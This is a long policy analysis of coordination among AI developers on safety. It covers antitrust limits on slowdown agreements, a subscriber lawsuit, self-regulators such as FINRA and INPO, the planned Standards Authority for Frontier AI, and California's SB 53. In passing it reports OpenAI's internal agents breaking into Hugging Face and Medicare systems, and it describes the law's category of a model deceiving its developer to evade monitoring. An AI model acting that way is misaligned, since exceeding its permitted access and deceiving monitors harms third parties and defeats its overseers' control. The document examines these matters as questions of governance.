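| Share an attacker's internet address | Almost always lawful | Protects it | Protects it for listed risks |
| Share a finding about a dangerous capability | Case by case | Mostly no protection | Protects it for listed risks |
| Agree on a minimum test | Case by case; usually lawful if open and voluntary | No protection | Probably protects it, with notice if the test can hold up a release |
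| Agree to delay a release | Possibly unlawful outright | No protection | Protects it, with notice |
| Refuse together to deal with a company | Often unlawful, sometimes outright | Excludes boycotts | Excludes boycotts from its protection for information sharing |

Sharing an attacker's address is the easiest case under competition law, but each company should still decide separately whether to block the account. If the companies decide together, and the account belongs to a reseller that also has honest customers, their decision comes closer to a boycott.

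Even here, companies have been timid. Just Security quotes Meserole telling Congress that the Frontier Model Forum's members took "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. Antitrust fears are probably a real obstacle, but the people reporting them would benefit from an exemption. Just Security also concedes that commercial and personal rivalries may be keeping the companies from cooperating.

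Suppose developer A tells developer B that its unreleased model can plan a cyberattack and will launch in March. B learns about a danger, but it also learns how long it has to prepare for A's launch, and may feel less pressure to hurry. A court would ask whether B needed to know the date. A warning that describes the danger and how to test for it, without the schedule or the training method, is much safer legally. A neutral evaluator could also collect findings from several developers and pass on only what the others need.

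Lawyers are fairly comfortable with rival companies agreeing on a common minimum test if outsiders can take part, the evidence is public, and every company may exceed the minimum. EU guidelines from 2023 similarly treat a standard as generally safe if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. But a voluntary standard does little when protection costs a company more than it saves, as in the airline baggage model.

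Lawyers expect the most trouble from agreements to delay releases. An agreement to withhold models could resemble a restriction of output and be, in Just Security's words, "potentially a per se violation". If a court used the rule of reason instead, the engineers' case would still count against the developers. In an American parallel to the European diesel case, the Justice Department accused US carmakers in 1969 of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it.

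A short delay with a clear end, such as two weeks while everyone fixes the same flaw, would be easier to defend than a general slowdown. The chip makers and software companies that kept the Spectre flaw secret for months coordinated when to publish it and its fixes, but they continued to sell their products. Just Security gives an intermediate example, in which several developers might want to give the government 90 days to examine a new model, instead of the 30 in a recent executive order, if their competitors did the same. Each can offer 90 days alone, but an agreement needs a legal basis. Encouragement from officials may not provide one, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies couldn't excuse price-fixing by showing that government employees had known of it and approved.

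A developer can decide on its own not to supply a company it considers reckless, but a joint refusal to deal is a boycott. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of fashion designers who wouldn't sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. It held that the guild couldn't police copying this way even if the copying was illegal. AI developers that jointly cut off a company for distilling their models would be in much the same position.

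In later rulings, courts have been more lenient towards groups that lack market power or don't control something their competitors need. Leading AI companies would struggle to use that defence, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent out much of the computing power that other developers depend on. If they jointly refused to rent computing power to a developer that had failed a safety test, they could put that developer out of business. An industry body that wants to expel or punish members therefore needs stronger legal protection than one that only publishes tests.

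### The cartel charge

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support. The next day Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading labs of seeking permission to form "a cartel by any other name".

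In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. He argues that a few dominant companies are using fear to win an exception from competition rules, and would then set the standards and the speed of progress for everybody else. As a precedent, he cites the US decision in 1975 to give three credit-rating agencies a special status without publishing how others could earn it. Those agencies later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. He also cites a 1985 EU exemption that carmakers had sought so they could control who sold and repaired their cars.

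The rating agencies are a good example of the danger of official approval without open criteria, though Gomez omits that regulators admitted four more firms before mergers brought the number back to three. Both precedents are closer to Allied Tube, where established companies used a safety standard to keep a competitor out, than to a cartel in the usual sense, because neither involved companies agreeing to hold back their own products. Cohere has an obvious commercial interest as a smaller competitor, but competition law exists partly to protect companies in that position.

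None of the leading labs seems to have answered Gomez by name, so their case has to come from their other statements. Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting technical progress, and he proposes that outside evaluators such as METR, with continuing access to each company, check whether companies keep their commitments. His proposal partly addresses the worry that the labs would judge their own compliance, but it doesn't settle who chooses the evaluators or whether smaller companies would have a vote.

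### The lawsuit and the requests for a waiver

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). OpenAI asked Congress to clarify whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*, 2026). But Altman said companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Talks about a standards body had started before Amodei's essay (The Information, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*).

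On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would make subscriptions worth less. They want triple damages and a court order ending the agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, which the engineers' case made unnecessary.

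The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If courts accept this reasoning, companies will have a reason to avoid asking whether their safety plans are lawful. Proving an agreement will be harder for the plaintiffs. Executives can praise a rival's essay without promising to do anything, and companies can work on a standards body without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the court had not yet certified a class as of 3 October. Anthropic presented its later six-week delay in training as its own decision, and deciding alone is also the legally safest way to slow down.

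The Trump administration has been hostile to an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek one while also lobbying for regulation (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the waiver in Amodei's essay, which would cover conversations.

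Congress has been more receptive. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but no such exemption had become law when the subscribers sued.

Critics of an exemption think cooperation can go ahead without one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and argue that companies can structure safety talks lawfully now. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law could recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation. It probably can for shared warnings and open tests, but the engineers' case makes that much harder to believe for an agreed slowdown.

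The Defense Production Act of 1950 also gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. Companies could use it for AI only if the administration wanted the agreement. They can also lobby together for a law that imposes the same delay on all of them. Antitrust law generally protects such lobbying, and even the subscribers who are suing don't object to it.

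## Proposals for an industry body that can discipline its members

Antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to punish a rival, but Congress has let several other industries do so. US stockbrokers, futures traders, electricity companies and horse-racing stables answer to self-regulatory organisations, each supervised by a government agency. Most of the 2026 plans for AI copy the stockbrokers' organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

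### How FINRA disciplines brokers

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that a public company can choose which stock exchange to list on, and so whose rules to follow, but a brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade securities. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

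FINRA writes the rules and the SEC reviews them. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and for the next 60 days the public can comment and the SEC can reverse it. A full rewrite of a rule takes effect only after public comment and SEC approval, which often take a few months. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself, though it rarely does.

FINRA's staff inspect firms and investigate suspected breaches. They can seek fines, repayment to customers, suspension or a permanent bar. A firm that disagrees can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Firms accept the smaller penalties, even ones they resent, because an expelled broker has no other body to join and has to stop trading.

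FINRA's record is mixed. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police those dealers but had not stopped the practice. The SEC then required the predecessor to have more outsiders on its board. Critics who fear that an AI self-regulator would protect a cartel could cite this case.

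Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme until it collapsed in 2008, had sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor. His fraud is weaker evidence against self-regulation than it looks, because most of it took place in an advisory business that FINRA did not oversee, and the SEC also missed it despite repeated tips.

The best data on ordinary misconduct come from FINRA's public records. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Egan, Matvos and Seru found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. Of the advisers who lost their jobs after misconduct, 44% found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA evidently makes misconduct public but does not remove most offenders from the industry. Nobody knows whether the SEC would have done better alone. According to Thomas, the SEC has consistently concluded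 that self-regulation's advantages outweigh its weaknesses, but the SEC would have much more work without it.

### Payment cards and nuclear plants

Two other industries discipline companies without a law that makes membership compulsory. One is the payment card industry. In 2006 Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB set up a council to maintain a common security standard for businesses that handle card data. The council writes the standard, but the card companies enforce it through a chain of contracts. Visa's rules bind a shop's bank, which binds the shop through its own contract. If thieves steal card numbers from the shop, Visa can charge the bank, which passes the bill on to the shop. A shop that keeps breaking the rules can lose the ability to take cards.

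Few retailers can survive that, yet compliance has been patchy. Verizon, which sells security assessments, reported that the share of organisations in full compliance at an interim check fell from 55% in 2016 to 28% in 2019. Large businesses hire an accredited assessor every year, but a pass can be weak evidence of security. Target passed its assessment weeks before criminals stole 40 million card numbers in late 2013. The payment processor Heartland had also passed before it lost about 130 million. Defenders of the standard reply that breached companies turn out not to have been complying at the time. That argument is partly circular, because an investigator who looks for a lapse after a theft will usually find one.

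Unlike FINRA, the card system also has no route of appeal to a public agency. When Visa collected about $13 million over a breach at the shoe retailer Genesco, Genesco had to sue Visa to try to recover the money.

The nuclear industry's body relies more on embarrassment. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shares them with all the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies feared that one more accident anywhere could close all their plants.

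INPO can't fine anyone, but two other organisations reinforce its judgements. The utilities' mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania illustrates how much INPO needs that help. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the utility's board to change its senior management, and the utility's two most senior executives left in 1988.

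US reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns have become much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator also tightened its rules over the same period, and owners had commercial reasons to keep plants running. INPO and the regulator both missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's lid as far as its thin steel lining.

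| Body | Why companies can't easily leave | Who inspects | Heaviest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FINRA | The law requires membership | FINRA's staff | Permanent bar from the business |
| Payment-card standard | Shops need to take cards | Accredited assessors, or the shop itself | Loss of card payments |
| INPO | Insurance, the regulator and other utilities' opinion | INPO's staff and rival plants' engineers | A bad grade, with higher premiums and pressure on the board |

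Like the utilities, AI developers could all face harsh laws after a disaster caused by one company's model. But most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so an engineer could explain a plant's problems to a visitor from another utility without losing customers to it. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Peer inspection would therefore be much harder for them, which is a reason to prefer outside auditors or a permanent staff.

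### From a law review idea to a White House draft

Thomas, then a Harvard law student, proposed an AI version of FINRA in the online journal Lawfare on 29 April 2026. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every developer above a certain size to join the Frontier Model Forum, which would become the industry's self-regulator. For example, if a new model scored above a set level on the Forum's test for biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. A developer that released the model anyway could be fined and have the model suspended.

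Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published their own plans in June. Google adopted FINRA's structure and called its version a "FARO" (Thomas, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, 2026). It wants the rules to cover foreign models too, and suggests that in the long run each country test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. OpenAI proposed an evaluator that cannot block a release, while Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or reverse one (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

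In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gave more detail in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Under his proposal, a standards body with federal oversight would set benchmarks, and any model that passed them would count as frontier, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. Developers would share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release, so that it could test whether they help with cyberattacks and biological threats, and check for attempts to get around safeguards and signs of deception.

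Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before deployment in the US. The body would first consult developers about its tests, but would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among leading developers if the danger seemed serious enough. Hassabis said he wanted the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

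This looked possible for a few weeks. Thomas, citing Bloomberg, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Fortune (2026) called Hassabis's idea "politically astute" because the administration had ruled out licensing AI models, and his proposed body would start out voluntary and at arm's length from the government.

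The White House drafted an executive order. According to The Information's account, summarised in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA publicly opposed the idea. The White House then reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

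The three companies responded by planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) revealed on 24 September. Unlike FINRA, it would have no government supervisor, at least at first. The reports of its planning leave much of the five questions from the start of this comparison unanswered.

| Question | What the planners intend | What remains open |
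| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom does it bind? | Developers of the most advanced models; Meta and many open-model developers probably not in the first round | Who can join, and whether anyone must |
| What does it cover? | Testing by third parties before release, reports of safety incidents, and how developers carry out earlier voluntary promises | Whether it will also run tests itself |
| What triggers action? | Benchmarks that the body will set | The benchmarks |
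| Who checks? | Outside auditors whom the body certifies | How it will divide the work with the government's testing centre |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing reported | Whether it can fine, suspend or expel a member |

The testing centre is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already examines some frontier models. According to 李, some of the planners doubt that it has the resources to handle the growing amount of testing and want to supplement its work.

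The planners had also discussed possible leaders for the body, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. For scientific adviser, they considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The planners had not yet approached some of these people. Without a government supervisor, the body's independence would depend heavily on who runs it.

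As of early December 2026, the Standards Authority was still a plan and had no members to discipline. There was no public sign that it had opened, appointed a chief executive or published any rules. The companies had aimed for the end of the year or early 2027, so it wasn't late.

Even after the body opens, the threat of expulsion may not deter its members. An expelled developer could keep selling its models unless customers, insurers or the government cared about membership. Thomas suggests that the federal government could buy AI only from companies that follow approved standards, which would give a self-regulator some of the leverage that card companies have over shops. Members could also agree by contract to pay fines, but these would have to be large. If a developer could make an extra $300 million by skipping a 30-day review, and had an even chance of getting caught, the fine would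 have to exceed $600 million to make skipping the review unprofitable on average. The largest penalty FINRA had imposed by 2021 was about $70 million, on the trading app Robinhood.

### The accord that companies signed in the meantime

Five days after The Information's report, a wider group of companies made promises at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories of the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which calls for internal controls and independent audits. President Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other," according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

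That overstates what the accord does, because it is voluntary and gives no signatory the power to punish another. It does include three companies that did not help plan the Standards Authority, two of them run by the men who had opposed the executive order. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a route to self-regulation but says that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One is whether it will stay voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving it legal force.

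Companies find it much easier to sign principles than to give someone the power to fine them. Several made another set of promises in December. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

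### The case for rules written by the industry

Supporters of a self-regulator think the government is too slow and knows too little. Companies keep most details of how they train and test their models secret, and the people who understand those details are expensive to hire. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. An industry-funded body could pay that, and could update a test within weeks if a new kind of model made it useless. If every developer had to join, none would lose customers by being careful. This would address the economic problem described earlier, in which companies skip protection that would benefit them all.

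The argument depends on compulsory membership, which the Standards Authority won't have unless Congress acts. A voluntary 30-day review gives an advantage to any developer that skips it. Expertise is a stronger argument, though Congress could in theory give a government agency the same freedom to hire. Thomas concedes this but thinks Congress never would, since it has given these advantages to self-regulators several times but never to an ordinary regulator.

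Few people in this debate have said what would change their minds. Hassabis comes closest, because he makes the compulsory stage depend on evidence that the tests work. Good evidence would be that the body's reviewers find dangers that developers' own testing missed, and that models that pass cause few serious incidents. If reviewers mostly confirmed what companies had already told them, or took six months to replace an outdated benchmark, the argument that an industry body offers speed and expertise would look weak.

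### Amodei's case for a government veto

Dario Amodei agrees that experts outside the government should do much of the testing. In June, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that third-party testing should be mandatory for frontier models, but that the government should have the power to block any model that presents unacceptable risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to stop releases from the start. It compared Hassabis's plan to FINRA, and Sam Altman's, a US-led forum of countries, to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

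Anthropic's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also require developers to publish regular risk reports and have an independent evaluator publish a review of them. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated breaches, according to Quartz (2026). This addresses the problem that a fixed fine can cost a company less than a delay. State laws would stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as strict.

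In November Amodei set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside each company, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier development. The outline would let the government block risky training as well as releases. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The outline goes further than the June plan because a model can be dangerous before its developer sells it, as the break-ins by OpenAI's internal agents showed.

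The best argument for a government veto is that a private body would find it very hard to stop a model from one of its own funders. INPO couldn't get Peach Bottom's managers replaced until the regulator had closed the plant. Amodei would presumably have less reason to insist on a veto if the Standards Authority held back a founder's flagship model over its objections and the founder complied, but no such test is possible yet.

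However, the FAA is not an entirely reassuring precedent. It had delegated much of its checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Any agency that lacks experts may come to depend on the companies it supervises, even if it has strong legal powers.

Political control of a government agency is a further problem. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants independent standards and audits because the White House would control a new agency. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, and argues that a private board with long, staggered terms would be better protected. The government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, then put similar pressure on OpenAI, and lifted both restrictions through informal talks. Those who worry about a political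 veto would want any veto to be based on published tests and open to challenge in court by the company.

### Opponents of a new body and critics of self-regulation

Zuckerberg and Huang opposed the White House plan, but their companies signed the September accord, and Zuckerberg spoke in favor of its layers of audits and controls. So he apparently objects less to checks on AI than to a new regulator with power over releases. The strongest case for his position is that a permanent body would find reasons to delay useful models, that its founders would set the terms, and that companies already have reasons to catch their own mistakes. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports the last point, but the Hugging Face break-in counts against it. If companies continued to have such incidents after going through the new audits, it would be hard to argue that audits without penalties are enough.

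Other critics think the Standards Authority would be too weak. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it, according to Stan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but asks why the industry should police itself. Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race down. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes create new institutions in response to worries about risk, without solving the problem.

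The history of the Nasdaq dealers supports these critics. Thomas's answer is to give independent members a majority of two or three on the board, much as FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. In April he wanted a seat for every company, but by July he preferred elected industry members, so that no single company could push rules that suited it. He also expects rivals to want each other inspected. They may want this when a rule hurts one company more than the rest, but all of them may be happy to neglect a rule that costs each of them money.

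Critics like these would probably not trust the body until it published its findings and punished one of its founders. Penalties for small outsiders would do little to reassure them and could make them more suspicious.

### The constitutional objection

The US Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, which limits how much legal force a self-regulator can have. Courts have held that a private group can't make rules that bind everyone else unless the government has the final say. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set working hours for the whole industry. Four years later it upheld a coal law under which producers only proposed prices and a federal commission approved them. FINRA likewise depends on a federal agency having the final say over its rules.

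Courts are still working out these limits. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law authorizing horse racing's self-regulator because the supervising agency couldn't change the self-regulator's rules. Congress gave the agency that power within weeks, but appeals courts then disagreed about whether the racing body could investigate and punish people on its own. In November 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

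These rulings weaken the argument that self-regulation is fast. In April Thomas proposed that an AI body's minor rule changes take effect at once, as FINRA's do. By July he had concluded that the supervisor must approve every new rule. Emergencies would be even harder to handle. If a released model was found to help people make a pathogen, the body would want to suspend the model within hours, but the Alpine ruling suggests that the body's most severe penalties may need a government official's approval. Having an official on call to sign such orders would solve much of the problem.

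As planned, the Standards Authority would avoid the constitutional objection because its power over companies would come only from their agreement to join. But it would lack the protection from antitrust law that comes with a statute, which would expose the companies to antitrust risk. A court ruling on an actual law would settle the constitutional question, but Congress has not passed such a law.

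### Compliance costs and smaller companies

Complying with a rule often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If passing the body's tests takes 20 engineers at $1 million a year each, the $20 million total is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $200 million. The bigger developer might even welcome a rule that burdens its smaller rivals more. The number of brokerages fell from about 5,000 when FINRA began in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023. This is consistent with compliance costs driving out small firms, though the financial crisis, mergers and a move towards businesses outside FINRA's remit could explain much of the fall.

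Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of compliance would keep almost nobody out. He would also fund the body through a charge on companies that supply computing power, which would pass it on to everyone who uses AI. This is a good answer for a company about to spend billions on training, but less convincing for one that finds a cheap way to build a capable model or adapts somebody else's open model.

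A lot depends on who decides which models count as frontier. Thomas would start with models trained using at least 10²⁶ operations, though he admits that this measures the scale of training and not what a model can do. He would have the government supervisor update the threshold, because established developers have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. The Standards Authority, by contrast, would decide for itself which models count as frontier.

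The plans also differ on open models. Hassabis would put open-source representatives on the board. Under Thomas's plan, companies that deploy open-weight models would follow the supervisor's rules but have no part in the self-regulator. 李 reports concern that the Standards Authority could make it hard for open-model developers to help write the standards, even though its tests may later apply to them. Data on compliance costs for companies of different sizes and on how many new developers enter the market would help test both sides' claims, but will not be available until the rules are in place. Before then, the founders could let smaller developers vote on the definition of a frontier model.

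## How each kind of promise is checked and enforced

Enforcement can mean detecting that a company broke a promise, penalizing it for the breach, or stopping what it is doing. FINRA can do all three to a stockbroker. In AI, different parties usually do each job, if anyone does. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected them and shut them out itself, and California sued OpenAI four months later.

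A check that works well for one purpose can be useless for another. For example, a journalist can expose a broken promise but can't fine anyone, and a fine that a company can easily afford won't stop a release.

### Checks on a company's own framework

A developer's own reviewers are in the best position to find a breach because they can see its logs, test results and unreleased models. Its managers can also stop a release immediately, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But the people who decide would also lose money by stopping. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, urges OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also says it is unclear whether any body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives, and it finds no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a threshold to a release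 decision.

Outside evaluators have less to lose, but they see only what the company shows them. METR could question Anthropic's position on the automated-research threshold because Anthropic had given it private data, but it had no power to fine Anthropic or delay its models. A company can also stop inviting an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, which gives the evaluator some reason to soften its criticism.

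Employees can reveal things that a published report or an invited evaluator would not, such as a test that the company skipped. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids developers from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If the employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This protection is strong but covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents.

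Late amendments narrowed the group of people covered by the whistleblower protections in California's AI law, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Lawmakers removed contractors from the group, according to a California Legislature analysis. An engineer outside the group has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not necessarily reports of a danger that breaks no law.

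### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's capability thresholds and safeguards, and how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, and handles incidents.

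When it releases a model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A developer that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework mostly risked bad publicity.

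*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The power to verify is the weaker part. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits by an independent firm from 2030, but the final law doesn't, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and let companies withhold their assessments of internal models from the public, according to the legislature's analysis. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will therefore depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi also thinks California needs to strengthen outside evaluation.

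A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines the term narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion worth of property in a single incident.

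Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face or Medicare break-ins, so OpenAI may not have had to report either under SB 53. The break-ins might still have fallen under the law's remaining category of reportable incident, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it proposed that the law require developers to monitor models during training and testing for incidents such as break-ins, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This requirement would directly address what went wrong in July. Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes the head of an AI software company, who thinks the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

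### The reward for writing a vaguer text

Enforcing companies' own safety frameworks gives them a reason to make vaguer promises. Suppose two developers test their models every three months, and both once finish three days late, as Anthropic did under its first policy. If one framework promises tests "every three months" and the other promises "regular" tests, only the first developer has broken SB 53, and it could owe $1 million.

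SB 53 limits this problem a little. A framework has to address every topic on the law's list, and a company that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. But the law sets no minimum standard for thresholds or safeguards, and it doesn't require advance notice. A company could apparently relax a rule, act on the new version, and publish it a few weeks later. Anthropic's own policy is stricter about timing and requires the company to publish changes by the day they take effect.

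A company can also keep its most ambitious promises out of the legally binding document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. This separation lets a company experiment with stricter rules without risking a penalty each time it misses one. But a reader who hears that California law now binds Anthropic to its framework could easily assume that this means the Responsible Scaling Policy.

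There is little evidence that the law has weakened frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that companies published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. The timing is consistent with the law giving companies a reason to promise less, but companies mostly blamed careless rivals for the weaker pause promises, and Anthropic had begun replacing specific tests with more flexible language in 2024, before SB 53 existed.

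The first public dispute under the law was over the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The group argued that the rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI read the clause as applying only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. A more precise clause would have settled the question, perhaps against OpenAI.

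In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This accusation should be easier to resolve than the first, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

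### New York and the European Union

According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. The final version of the act largely follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of those in the version they first passed. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the New York and California laws.

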